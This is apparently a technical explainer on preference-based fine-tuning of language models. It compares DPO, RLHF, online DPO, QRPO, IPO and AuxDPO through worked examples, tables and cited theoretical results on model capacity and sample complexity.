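*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO) changes the reward so that Z is known in advance. Estimating Z by sampling is hopeless at low β, because a few rare responses with high rewards dominate the average. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and β = 0.1, it takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. QRPO therefore replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. If scores rarely tie, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, which gives

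Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The best policy makes a top-ranked response 10 times as likely as before and a median one about 0.07 times as likely. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's original rewards has no effect, because it doesn't change their ranks. The sizes of the reward gaps are also lost, though one can reshape the quantiles afterwards. A prompt with only poor responses gets the same targets as one with only good ones. The method also needs sampled responses to estimate the quantiles. On LeetCode programming problems, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average share of passed tests from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

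Ratings do not always require these repairs. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, start from pairs in which each response has a rating, and use only the difference between the two. One of their losses adds

(rating gap − implicit reward gap)² / 2v

to the DPO loss, where v is the assumed variance of the rating gaps. Z(x) cancels as usual, and so does any tendency of the raters to be generous on a particular prompt. The ratings can reduce the number of comparisons needed, which a later section takes up.

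Viano and colleagues motivate their work by noting that a preference does not show whether both responses are good, in which case the model should imitate both, or both are bad. A rating gap does not show this either, because ratings of 5 and 4 have the same gap as 2 and 1. Even the ratings themselves would not be enough to decide whether to make a response more likely. Under the best policy, a response becomes more likely if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which depends on what else the reference policy might write. A response rated 2 could therefore become more likely on a prompt where most responses would get a 1.

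### Episodes of different lengths

In robotics and games, labellers often compare short segments of behaviour of equal length, and the learned reward applies to each step. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step adds 10c to the total for each ten-step segment, so comparing these segments cannot determine c. The constant doesn't change which policy is best if every episode has the same length, but it can if episodes can end early, because it adds more to the total reward of longer episodes.

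Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to each step's reward turns the loss into a gain of 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues report that this problem had dramatic effects in their own experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make all episodes the same length.

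Their repair is a different model of how people choose. It assumes that people prefer the segment with less regret, which here means how far the segment's actions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)),

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from a given state. Suppose the agent starts five steps from the goal. Two steps towards it have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and two steps away have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The rewards within both segments add up to −2, so the usual model predicts a 50% preference. The regret model predicts that people prefer the steps towards the goal 98% of the time. Adding 2 to every reward would change which steps count as mistakes, so the comparisons would no longer fit.

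Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always determine a reward with the right set of best policies, even if the labellers never make errors. The usual model lacks this guarantee for two other reasons. As explained earlier, labels without errors don't record the sizes of reward gaps. They therefore can't show whether to accept an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize, because the labels are the same for a prize of 9 as for a prize of 11. And if every segment is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about how much to discount later rewards, which can also change the best policy.

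The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions regardless of luck, which is doubtful in areas where they lack expertise. But on a simulated delivery task, it predicted the choices of people recruited online better than the usual model did, and led to better policies.

For complete responses to a single prompt, the two models make the same predictions, because both responses start from the same state and no reward remains after they end. Complete responses also differ in length, so comparing them would reveal a constant added to every token. If labellers compared fragments of equal length, the constant would again be undetectable.

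## Can a real network express the reward that is needed?

The representation theorem assumes that training can change the probability of any response without affecting the others. But a language model with d parameters can change in only d independent ways, and each change affects its responses to many prompts at once. The implicit reward has the same limit because it comes from the model's probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what DPO learns when the model can't express the true reward.

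### DPO as a projection

If there are m combinations of prompt and response, a reward function is a point in a space with m dimensions. Each setting of a model's d parameters gives one implicit reward function, so all the settings form a surface with at most d dimensions. For a real model, m is vastly larger than d, as we saw when counting 24-token continuations. Almost every reward function therefore lies off the surface, even if we treat reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt as the same.

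Suppose people's choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with a true reward r*. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO with unlimited data picks the implicit reward r that minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(p*(y preferred to y′) ‖ p_r(y preferred to y′)).

The sum runs over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. The weight n is how often labellers compare the pair, p* is the true preference probability, and p_r is the probability that r predicts. The result follows because the expected DPO loss on a pair is this KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. Gopalan and colleagues call the result a projection of the true reward onto the surface, meaning the point on the surface nearest to the true reward. Distance here is error in predicted choices, and frequently compared pairs count for more.

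If the model can express the true reward, the minimum is zero and the weights make no difference, as long as chains of comparisons link the responses. If it can't, every implicit reward gets some pairs wrong, and the weights determine which ones. Pukdee and colleagues found the same dependence when preferences formed a cycle, which no reward function could fit. Here the true reward fits the preferences perfectly, but the model can't express it.

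### A model with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability one third and the expected reward is 1. B has the highest reward, so θ should be negative.

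With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a constant. No value of θ can match the true rewards, because putting A above C requires a positive θ and putting B above C requires a negative one. Each kind of comparison pulls θ towards a different value:

- A against C has a true gap of 1 and an implicit gap of θ, so the best fit is θ = 1.
- A against B has a true gap of −1 and an implicit gap of 2θ, so the best fit is θ = −0.5.
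- B against C has a true gap of 2 and an implicit gap of −θ, so the best fit is θ = −2.

The table shows the policy DPO approaches as one kind of comparison comes to dominate the data. The last column is the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all A against C | 1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
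| DPO, nearly all A against B | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all B against C | −2 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best policy with this one parameter | −1.00 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Best unrestricted policy | – | 24%, 67%, 9% | 1.58 | 1.31 |

When nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the learned reward ranks A above B, although people prefer B to A 73% of the time.

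The usual explanations don't apply here, because the data are unlimited, the labellers follow Bradley-Terry, DPO minimises its loss exactly, and the reference policy gives every response a good chance. The data also identify the reward. An unrestricted policy trained on the same comparisons would learn the right gaps, because even a small share of an unlimited dataset is unlimited. The imbalance doesn't have to be extreme. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO lowers the expected reward once A against C makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons.

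RLHF avoids the problem if its explicit reward model can give each response its own score. The reward model then learns the true reward differences whatever the mix of comparisons, and the second stage finds θ = −1.00. With a correct reward model, exact RLHF never reduces the expected reward below the reference policy's, because it could keep that policy and incur no penalty.

DPO goes wrong because it fits comparisons that have little to do with choosing θ. A small change in θ moves probability between A and B and hardly affects C. At θ = 0.1, C's probability is 33.2% instead of 33.3%. The best θ therefore depends mainly on the gap between A and B. DPO still has to use θ to predict the comparisons with C, because θ is its only parameter.

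### Adding variables to absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues extend this reasoning to any smooth model by assuming that β is large. The policy then stays close to the reference, and a flat surface approximates the curved one well. Write g(x, y) for the gradient of log π_ref(y|x), which measures how much each parameter would change the log probability of the response. Near the reference, the implicit reward is β times the product of g with the change in the parameters. The best change for the penalised objective is

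θ* − θ₀ = (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E[r(x, y) g(x, y)].

Here θ₀ is the reference model's parameters, F is the average of g times its own transpose, and the averages are over prompts and the reference policy's responses. The true reward r affects the best policy only through E[r g], so two reward functions have the same best policy if their difference δ satisfies E[δ g] = 0.

For an unrestricted policy, only per-prompt constants satisfy this condition, but for a limited model, many other choices of δ do too. In the example, any δ that is the same for A and B satisfies it, so rewards of 1, 2 and 50 lead to the same θ as rewards of 1, 2 and 0 when β is large enough.

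Gopalan and colleagues use this freedom in a method called AuxDPO. It adds an extra variable δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data:

−log σ(implicit reward gap + δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l)), subject to E[δ g] = 0.

The extra variables can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express and does not require. Only the policy is kept after training. In the example with β = 1, the δ for A and B must be equal, so it cancels when labellers compare A with B, and those comparisons give θ = −0.5. Setting δ to 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C then fits the other comparisons exactly, so θ no longer depends on how often each pair is compared. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough β, AuxDPO comes as close as desired to the best policy the model can express.

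That guarantee weakens when β is small. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives −0.050, close to the best value of −0.053, but at β = 1 it gives −0.5 when the best value is −1.00. Developers often use a β of 0.1 or less. In the example, the error is harmless at β = 0.1 because both AuxDPO and the best policy give B a probability above 99%, but nothing ensures that it would be harmless in a real model.

### Does AuxDPO work in language models?

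Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements of chatbot answers. They tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult questions with ten possible answers each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Two other variants of DPO, IPO and DPOP, reached 31.7% and 32.6%. On history questions, DPO reduced accuracy from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro itself, treating the right answer as preferred to a wrong one, the difference between the two methods was smaller, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

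The gains are large, but it isn't clear that they come from fixing the projection. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, not the reward behind UltraFeedback's preferences. The experiments also don't include RLHF, so they can't show that AuxDPO moves the policy closer to RLHF's solution.

The method that Gopalan and colleagues ran also differs from their theory. A dataset of n pairs contains 2n responses, each with its own gradient g of d numbers. If these gradients are linearly independent, as they can be whenever 2n ≤ d, the extra variables δ must all be zero to satisfy the constraint on the dataset, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. In that case, under the flat approximation, DPO can already fit any rewards on the dataset, so there is no misfit for δ to absorb. Gopalan and colleagues say that n is typically much smaller than d. For large models, they replace the constraint with a penalty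 computed on one batch at a time, and deliberately stop δ from shrinking to zero. The extra variables may therefore help for some other reason, perhaps by reducing the pressure to fit every label.

Their tests with fewer trainable parameters support the theory better. They trained only the last quarter, half or three quarters of the network's blocks, and in some runs only the last block or a small adapter within it. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the most restricted settings, where the theory predicts the most misfit. But it also helped when every parameter could change. With full training on UltraFeedback, DPO made Qwen3-0.6B about 8% worse at favouring the better responses in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while AuxDPO made it about 18% better. In a talk introducing the method, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) said only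 that it could alleviate "some, if not all" of the problems.

### Which method wins when a model is too limited?

The comparison with RLHF so far has assumed that the explicit reward model can express the true reward. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, dropped this assumption too. They compared how well the methods do on the penalised objective under the true reward, again with unlimited data and exact optimisation. They also included online DPO, which collects comparisons between new responses from the current policy during training instead of using a fixed dataset.

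| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy model express the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO and online DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both models express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
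| No | No, and the policy model expresses more rewards | Either RLHF or DPO can win |
| No | No, and the reward model expresses more rewards | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

Most of their proofs use small variations on one example. It has the same one-parameter policy as before, but A and B now both have reward 1, and C has reward 0. If all pairs are equally common, the comparisons of A with C and B with C pull θ in opposite directions, so DPO leaves it at zero. The policy stays uniform, and its penalised objective is 0.67 when β = 0.1. RLHF with a correct reward model moves θ to about 10 or −10, which puts nearly all the probability on one of the two good responses and raises the objective to 0.89. With β above about one third, the penalty would outweigh the gain in reward, and RLHF would also stay at the uniform policy. Gopalan and colleagues call this example degenerate because of its symmetry.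 In it, DPO fails to improve the policy, whereas in their own example DPO makes the policy worse.

DPO does better when the limits are reversed, so that the policy is unrestricted but the explicit reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit then gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF learns nothing and stays at 0.67. DPO gives A and B a probability of almost one half each and reaches 0.96. Shi and colleagues say they include this case for completeness, though a reward model is sometimes much smaller than the policy. They cite Ouyang and colleagues, who used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

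If the two models can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO learn the same reward, because they minimise the same loss over the same functions. DPO's policy is already the best one for its implicit reward, so the second stage of RLHF arrives at the same policy. RLHF avoids DPO's failure in the example of Gopalan and colleagues because its reward model doesn't have the policy's limits. If the reward model could only express rewards of the form θ, −θ and 0, RLHF would fail in the same way, despite its second stage of training. With nearly all comparisons between A and C, it would learn 1, −1 and 0, and the expected reward would fall to 0.85.

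### When does fresh data help?

Online DPO can do better than both methods because it changes which comparisons are common. In Shi and colleagues' example, the rewards for A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and θ must stay between −2 and 2. Raising θ has the benefit of making A more likely, but it also lowers B's implicit reward below C's. When all pairs are equally common, the comparisons of B with C keep θ at about 0.76, and the expected reward is 15.8.

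Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy. As A becomes more likely, comparisons of B with C fall from one third of all comparisons between different responses to about 2%. That is too few to keep θ lower, so it rises to its limit of 2, and the expected reward reaches 21.0. The projection is still imperfect, but its errors now fall on pairs that the policy rarely produces.

This suggests that a learned reward is better judged by its errors on responses from the policy it leads to. Shi and colleagues show that the gradient of the true objective matches that of the squared error in the reward gap between two responses, averaged over pairs from that policy. Errors on responses that the policy never writes don't affect this average. Ordinary reward training instead averages its errors over the pairs in the dataset.

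Fresh data are not always enough. If the rewards in the example are 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stays at θ = 0 and reaches a penalised objective of 8.0, compared with 9.9 for the best policy available. Shi and colleagues found the same failure with a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO follow the true objective. The scheme works well when the implicit reward is nearly right, but the remaining error can be large when the model can't express the true reward.

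The last two rows of the table rest on artificial examples. In one, the reward model can express only a single reward function, and in another, the policy model can express every policy except the optimal one. Shi and colleagues also give a case in which a richer reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but the difference in the penalised objective is only about 0.000005. These examples prove that neither method is always better, but they give little evidence of how often one beats the other or by how much.

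### The GPT-2 experiments

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. A publicly available reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward, so they knew every preference probability exactly. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran each comparison with three random seeds.

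As predicted, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was limited. The methods also differed when both were limited, and Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to the reward model being too weak.

Some of RLHF's advantage with the limited policy must come from how the methods train, because RLHF also had an advantage when neither model was limited, where the theory predicts a tie. That advantage grew with the scale of the reward. These tests compare RLHF with online DPO, so they don't show how ordinary DPO performs on a fixed dataset.

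### Is the policy more likely to be too limited than the reward model?

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder task than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, and the best choice depends on the soft value described earlier. In their two-token example, the true reward is a simple linear function of the features, but the best policy for the first token also depends on the log of an average of exponentials, which can be a complicated function even when the reward is simple. They also prove that an explicit reward model can need fewer comparisons, which the next section covers.

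*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a simple program accepts or rejects each response. As β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference policy restricted to accepted responses. The paper cites proofs that, for some reference models and simple checking programs, no standard language model can match this target. A crossword shows why this is plausible. Checking a completed grid is easy, but a model that fills in one square at a time would have to choose the first letter based on how many valid grids start with it. The paper adds that the best policy a standard language model can reach in these cases may be very different from the target.

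An explicit reward model could handle this case easily, since it only has to do the checking. But RLHF still couldn't produce the ideal policy, because the policy model can't express it. RLHF's advantage over DPO is that it searches for the best policy the model can express.

### Later results on equivalence

Three papers from 2026 revisit when RLHF and DPO are equivalent. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that online DPO and repeated reward learning give identical policies at every step if they use the same data and optimise exactly. The paper defines the policy class as the set of best policies for the reward class, so the two classes match by construction. The result agrees with the tie that Shi and colleagues found. Online DPO beat RLHF in their work only because the two methods had different data.

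*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes a constrained version of DPO with provable guarantees that don't require a reward model. The guarantees hold up to the sum of three errors, which come from approximation, optimisation and limited data. A model that can't express the required policy has a large approximation error, so the guarantees don't remove the problem that Gopalan and colleagues describe.

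*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that when labellers answer at random with probability γ, DPO's reward error is proportional to γ, while RLHF's is proportional only to γ², provided that the reward class contains a function that close to the truth. But a class can contain a good reward without training selecting it. If γ is 10% and the true reward gap is 2, labellers pick the better response 84% of the time instead of 88%. Both methods use the same loss, so with enough capacity both will fit the 84% and learn a gap of about 1.68. RLHF would have an advantage only if its reward model allowed for the random answers, and one could make the same correction to DPO's loss.

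### Do the failures matter for large models?

The examples have one parameter and three responses, so they prove that DPO can fail in this way but not that it often does. The worked example doesn't depend on a large β, although the general analysis and AuxDPO's guarantee do. For any β, DPO sets θ to 1/β when nearly all comparisons are between A and C. At β = 0.1, it puts almost all the probability on A and gets an expected reward of about 1, when almost 2 is possible.

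Model size is a stronger reason for doubt. The largest model in either set of experiments has 8 billion parameters, and larger models can express more. Real datasets are also small enough that this matters. OLMo 3 used 260,000 pairs, and a network with billions of parameters can probably fit nearly all of their labels, since large networks can often fit even random ones. If the model can match the right reward gap on every training pair, it doesn't have to fit rare comparisons worse to fit frequent ones better. Many datasets also have only one pair per prompt, so the three-way conflict in the example can't arise within a prompt, though fitting pairs from different prompts can still require conflicting changes to the same parameters.

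However, fitting the dataset requires much less of a network than expressing the true reward. The projection result covers every response that labellers might compare, while the dataset covers a tiny fraction of them. For the rest, the policy depends on how the network generalises. Developers also often stop training before the model fits every label, or train only a small adapter, and both choices reduce what the model can express in practice.

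The most direct test on a language model would be to keep the true reward fixed, change only how often each pair appears, and see whether DPO's policy changes. Neither group of researchers reports doing this. According to the projection result, the policy should change if the model is too limited, and the effect should shrink as more parameters become trainable.

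## How many comparisons does learning take?

A dataset may be too small to find the right reward even when the model can express it and unlimited comparisons would determine it. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides DPO's error into three parts, caused by preferences that no reward function fits, a model that is too limited, and having only finitely many comparisons. Only the last part shrinks as comparisons accumulate. How fast it shrinks depends on how much the model assumes about rewards in advance, and the unrestricted policy class in the representation theorem makes no such assumptions.

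### Why a table of rewards cannot learn

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. An unrestricted policy class amounts to a table with a separate reward for each of them, and such a table cannot score a response that nobody has compared.

Even the responses in the dataset get too few comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scored 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. Scoring N items on a common scale takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. A typical preference dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in one pair. If that is true of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs, the dataset has 520,000 responses, and scoring them would take at least about 6.8 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

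Learning the reward gap within a single pair also takes many labels. If people prefer one response with probability p, an estimate of the gap from m labels has a standard error of about 1/√(m · p(1 − p)). Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes about 500 labels for a true gap of 1. It takes about 15,000 for a gap of 5, because the size of the gap can be estimated only from how often people pick the worse response, which they do less than 1% of the time.

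### One label per prompt

With one label per prompt, each winning response has won 100% of its comparisons. Training therefore pushes the reward gap towards infinity, as described earlier for items that win every comparison, and the table scores a 55% preference the same as a certain one.

Sun and colleagues report a related warning from Azar and colleagues (2023) that the Bradley-Terry assumption can make DPO overfit when the sampled preferences are deterministic. This can happen even when people are uncertain, because collecting only one label per pair makes the sampled preferences deterministic.

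Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and β = 1. A labeller picks the better response 73% of the time. The table below averages over the two possible labels. It includes IPO, Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO. IPO's loss is the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and 1/(2β).

| | Probability of the labelled winner | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
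|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO, fitted exactly | 100% | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| IPO, fitted exactly | 62% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Best policy (73% on the better response) | – | 0.73 | 0.62 |

DPO's exact fit scores much worse on the objective it is meant to optimise than the reference policy does with no further training. The fitted policy puts all its probability on whichever response won, whatever the value of β, so β no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference. IPO stops at an implicit reward gap of 0.5 and scores slightly better than the reference.

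The drawback is that IPO learns something other than the Bradley-Terry reward. With unlimited labels its implicit gap is p − 0.5, so preferences of 99% and 99.9% produce almost the same gap. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, found that IPO's squared loss beat DPO's logistic loss on a summarisation task. They attribute this to the curvature of the losses. The logistic loss is nearly flat where gaps are large, so very different gaps fit about equally well, while the squared loss is equally curved everywhere. That seems right, but part of IPO's advantage may come from having an easier target.

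Real networks never reach an infinite gap. They share parameters between prompts, and developers usually stop training early. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as another restriction on the policy class. With early stopping, how far the policy moves depends on the length of training as well as on β.

### What features buy

A reward model avoids the table's problem by computing rewards from features that many responses share. In the simplest case the reward is θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d known features of the prompt and response and θ is a list of d weights.

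For this case, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

root-mean-square error in the reward gaps ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and the average is over the pairs in the dataset. The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the formula. With d = 1,000 features and n = 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.1, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

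The bound assumes that the true reward is linear in features that stay fixed during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's reward model could also change its features. Sun and colleagues drop the linearity assumption and prove that a multilayer network on top of fixed embeddings converges to the true preference probabilities. But ignoring a logarithmic factor, their error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures how smooth the true reward is, and d is the dimension of the embeddings. If s = 4 and d = 1,000, halving the bound takes about 10^75 times as many comparisons. The theorem covers every reward function of that smoothness, including extremely complicated ones. If real reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, the rewards they learn must be much simpler than smoothness alone requires.

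### Why fitting well is not enough

The linear bound averages errors over pairs in the dataset. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on politeness, and an error in that weight doesn't affect the average. That error could still matter a great deal for a policy that can vary its politeness.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can lead to poor performance from a greedy policy, one that always picks the response with the highest learned reward. On some problems, a greedy policy based on the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however large n is.

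Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times, but C with B only once. C has a 50% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fit gives C the highest reward allowed, and the greedy policy picks C and loses 1 unit of reward. The average loss is therefore about 0.5, and another million comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimism, which ranks responses by a cautious estimate of their reward instead of the best guess. In the example, a 95% lower limit on A's advantage over B is about 0.9. C's one win is compatible with a true win rate as low as 5%, so the corresponding limit for C is −2.9, and the pessimistic policy picks A. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of such a policy shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), as long as the data cover the best policy well enough. That condition is needed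 because pessimism would also reject C if C were the best response.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF's second stage can serve as a form of pessimism. The penalty is only a rough substitute, because it discourages responses that the reference policy rarely generates, which are not necessarily the ones that labellers rarely compared.

### Does RLHF need fewer comparisons than DPO?

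Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods using linear rewards with d_R features and policies whose log probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. They measure regret in true reward, without the KL penalty. If both models can express what they need to, then up to constants and logarithms the bounds are

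RLHF: β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R / n),

DPO: β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + d_P / (βn).

The policy π_opt maximises the true reward with no penalty, and the shared first term arises because both methods aim at a penalised objective instead. With 1,000 features for each method and β = 0.1, the remaining RLHF and DPO terms are equal at 100,000 comparisons. RLHF's term is smaller with fewer comparisons, and DPO's is smaller with more. DPO's term also grows as β shrinks, so Nika and colleagues recommend setting β in proportion to √(d_P/n), which gives both methods the same dependence on n.

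The constants in these bounds can also be large. RLHF's bound contains the factor 2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F), where F limits the size of the rewards. For rewards between −2.5 and 2.5, the factor is about 150. It is this large for the same reason that a gap of 5 took so many labels to measure. Each bound also has a coverage factor, which grows when some combination of features hardly varies within pairs. If one feature differs by 1 in one pair out of 10,000 and is equal in the rest, the coverage factor is about 100.

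Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF seems to do better than DPO when the dimensions are equal and the sample is small. But if the methods use the same features, they produce the same policy from the same data, apart from the effect of any limits on parameter size. The argument given earlier for unlimited data also holds for limited data. The two bounds then apply to the same policy, and they differ because of how they were proved.

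The number of comparisons needed differs meaningfully only when the reward is simpler than the policy it leads to. Nika and colleagues expect this in tasks with many steps, where a reward with few features can require a complicated policy.

### When a simple reward needs a complicated policy

Shi and colleagues construct such a case with two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, so the true reward weights are sparse, with all but k equal to zero. To choose the first token well, the policy also needs the soft value of what follows. Shi and colleagues choose the reference policy so that this soft value depends on many features. Adding it to the reward makes the policy's weights dense, with few or no zeros.

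A reward learner can exploit sparsity by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most of them to zero. Shi and colleagues prove that this learner's squared error in reward gaps, averaged over the dataset, is at most of order √(k log d / n). DPO has a dense target, and its error is at least of order d/n. Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights at their correct values for both methods, so they compare the methods only on the first token.

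They also analyse a reward learner that searches directly for the best set of k features. Its error is of order k log d / n, but the search is computationally much harder. The table gives the three expressions for d = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants.

| Comparisons | Reward learning with the penalty | Reward learning with the harder search | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
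| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.0007 | 0.010 |

The practical method has a smaller bound than DPO only below about 14,500 comparisons. Above that, the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for reward learning, but it doesn't show that reward learning is worse either, because its bound is only an upper limit. The harder search keeps a 14-fold advantage at every sample size.

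Developers don't usually train reward models in either of these ways. They use plain maximum likelihood, for which the proof by Shi and colleagues gives an error of order d/n for both methods. So the theorem identifies structure that a reward learner could use, but doesn't show that ordinary RLHF uses it. DPO's disadvantage also depends on not being able to compute the soft value. Given the dense part of its target, a learner could subtract it and look for the sparse remainder. Shi and colleagues consider computing the soft value intractable, which is reasonable for long responses.

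They also tested GPT-2-large on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, using the same settings for both. On both kinds of label, the explicit reward model did better than the DPO model as the number of comparisons fell.

This supports the practical claim that reward models need less data, at least at this scale. It is weaker evidence for the sparsity explanation, because nobody knows whether the rewards behind these labels are sparse. Shi and colleagues also don't mention a sparsity penalty in this test. The two kinds of model generalise differently for other reasons too, which could explain the result.

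### Responses outside the data

As the earlier example with A, B and C showed, DPO's loss doesn't depend on the probability of a response that nobody compares. RLHF's second stage, by contrast, calculates the KL penalty on responses the policy itself writes. Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.1%. A DPO policy could raise this to 99% without changing its loss. RLHF would choose C more than half the time only if the reward model put C ahead of the other responses by about 0.7 with β = 0.1, or 6.9 with β = 1. The reward model wasn't trained on any comparisons with C either, so an error of 0.7 is quite possible, and the KL penalty gives less protection when β is small.

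Shi and colleagues cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) as evidence that this matters in practice. By their account, the study found that DPO can arrive at biased solutions that exploit responses unlike those in its data. It also found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when the researchers used large batches, normalised advantages and a gradually updated reference policy.

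Viano and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient, the sum over responses of π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x), averaged over prompts, where π_data is the policy that generated the responses in the dataset. Suppose π_data generated A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. The best policy in the earlier example, with probabilities of 78%, 17% and 4%, has a coefficient of about 1.5, whereas a policy that always generates C has a coefficient of 100.

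The DPO bound that Viano and colleagues quote grows with the square root of the largest coefficient of any policy in the class, including policies nobody would want. To get the same guarantee in this example, DPO therefore needs almost 70 times as many comparisons as a method whose bound depends only on the best policy's coefficient. Viano and colleagues prove such a bound for a version of their method that adds a chi-squared penalty, but they found that the penalty can make training numerically unstable.

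For text, ratios of probabilities quickly become too large to be useful. If the best policy is twice as likely as the data source to choose each token of a 100-token response, it is 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely to write the whole response. Agarwal and colleagues use a weaker condition, which compares errors instead of probabilities. The average squared reward error on the best policy's responses must be at most a constant times the average on the data, after subtracting the data's average reward for each prompt. Data that vary enough in the relevant features can satisfy this without containing the best responses. Such variation doesn't help a table in this way, because a table shares no features between responses.

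Fresh comparisons can also correct the problem, because if the policy starts to write C, labellers will see C in the next round and can reject it. Shi and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2024) for the result that online DPO needs milder coverage conditions than DPO on a fixed dataset.

### What ratings and better comparisons save

A rating of the gap between two responses measures how much better one is, while estimating this from preferences takes repeated labels. If the ratings have a noise variance of 1, averaging 100 of them gives a standard error of 0.1, whether the true gap is 1 or 5. Measuring a gap of 5 with the same precision took 15,000 preference labels.

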